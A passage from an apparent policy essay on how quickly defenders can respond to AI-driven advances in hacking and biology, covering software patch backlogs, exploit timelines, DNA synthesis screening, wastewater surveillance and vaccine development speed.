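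Fixing flaws may now take longer than finding them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. A company that learned of 1,000 flaws and fixed eight each working day would need about six months, which is nearly all of the lag. A volunteer project that fixed one each working day would need about four years. Both should start with the flaws that would do the most damage.

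Users then have to install the repairs. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. RAND describes criminals who, between 2015 and 2018, attacked computers that were still vulnerable to flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. Automatic updates can reach most browsers and phones well within four months. A hospital with an old scanner that no longer gets patches could use the same four months to separate it from the rest of the network.

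Attackers are also getting faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Because a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, an organisation that takes a month to install patches is exposed for most of that month, no matter how much warning the software company had.

### Preparing for biological attacks

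Nobody has measured the lag in biology as carefully as AISI has in hacking. If it is also a matter of months, most biological defences will take too long to build unless governments start before a dangerous model appears. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls it plausible that AI's biological abilities will jump within six to twelve months as sharply as its hacking abilities did with Mythos.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. An attacker can't remove this obstacle by downloading a better model. In one scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected compulsory screening and AI safeguards together to remove most of the extra epidemic risk created by AI, but their forecast does not separate the two effects.

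Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening tools missed many dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Suppliers can install such an update within the lag, but a government needs much longer to make every supplier screen its orders. The United States published a framework for federally funded buyers in 2024, and President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. A buyer without federal money could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, at home or abroad.

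Disease surveillance can reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill up, though it can't prevent an attack. British officials found poliovirus in London sewage samples collected from February 2022, declared a national incident in June and offered children booster vaccinations in August. They found no cases of paralysis in the city. The officials were looking for a familiar virus and already had a vaccine. Laboratories would have to examine much more of the genetic material in a sample to find an engineered virus that nobody has seen before.

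A surveillance network also takes time to build. The United States launched its national sewage-monitoring system in September 2020 and had a little over 400 testing sites by February 2022, about 17 months later, despite the urgency of the pandemic. That is more than twice the seven months at the top of AISI's latest range for the lag in hacking. A country with an existing network could use a lag of several months to add sites and train staff, but a country starting from nothing would probably not finish in time.

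After an attack, a country needs to respond quickly. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine nearly 11 months later. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Even if they achieve that, a virus could spread around the world before most people were vaccinated. Respirator masks and better ventilation can slow many airborne diseases in the meantime, and governments can buy them before they know which virus they will face.
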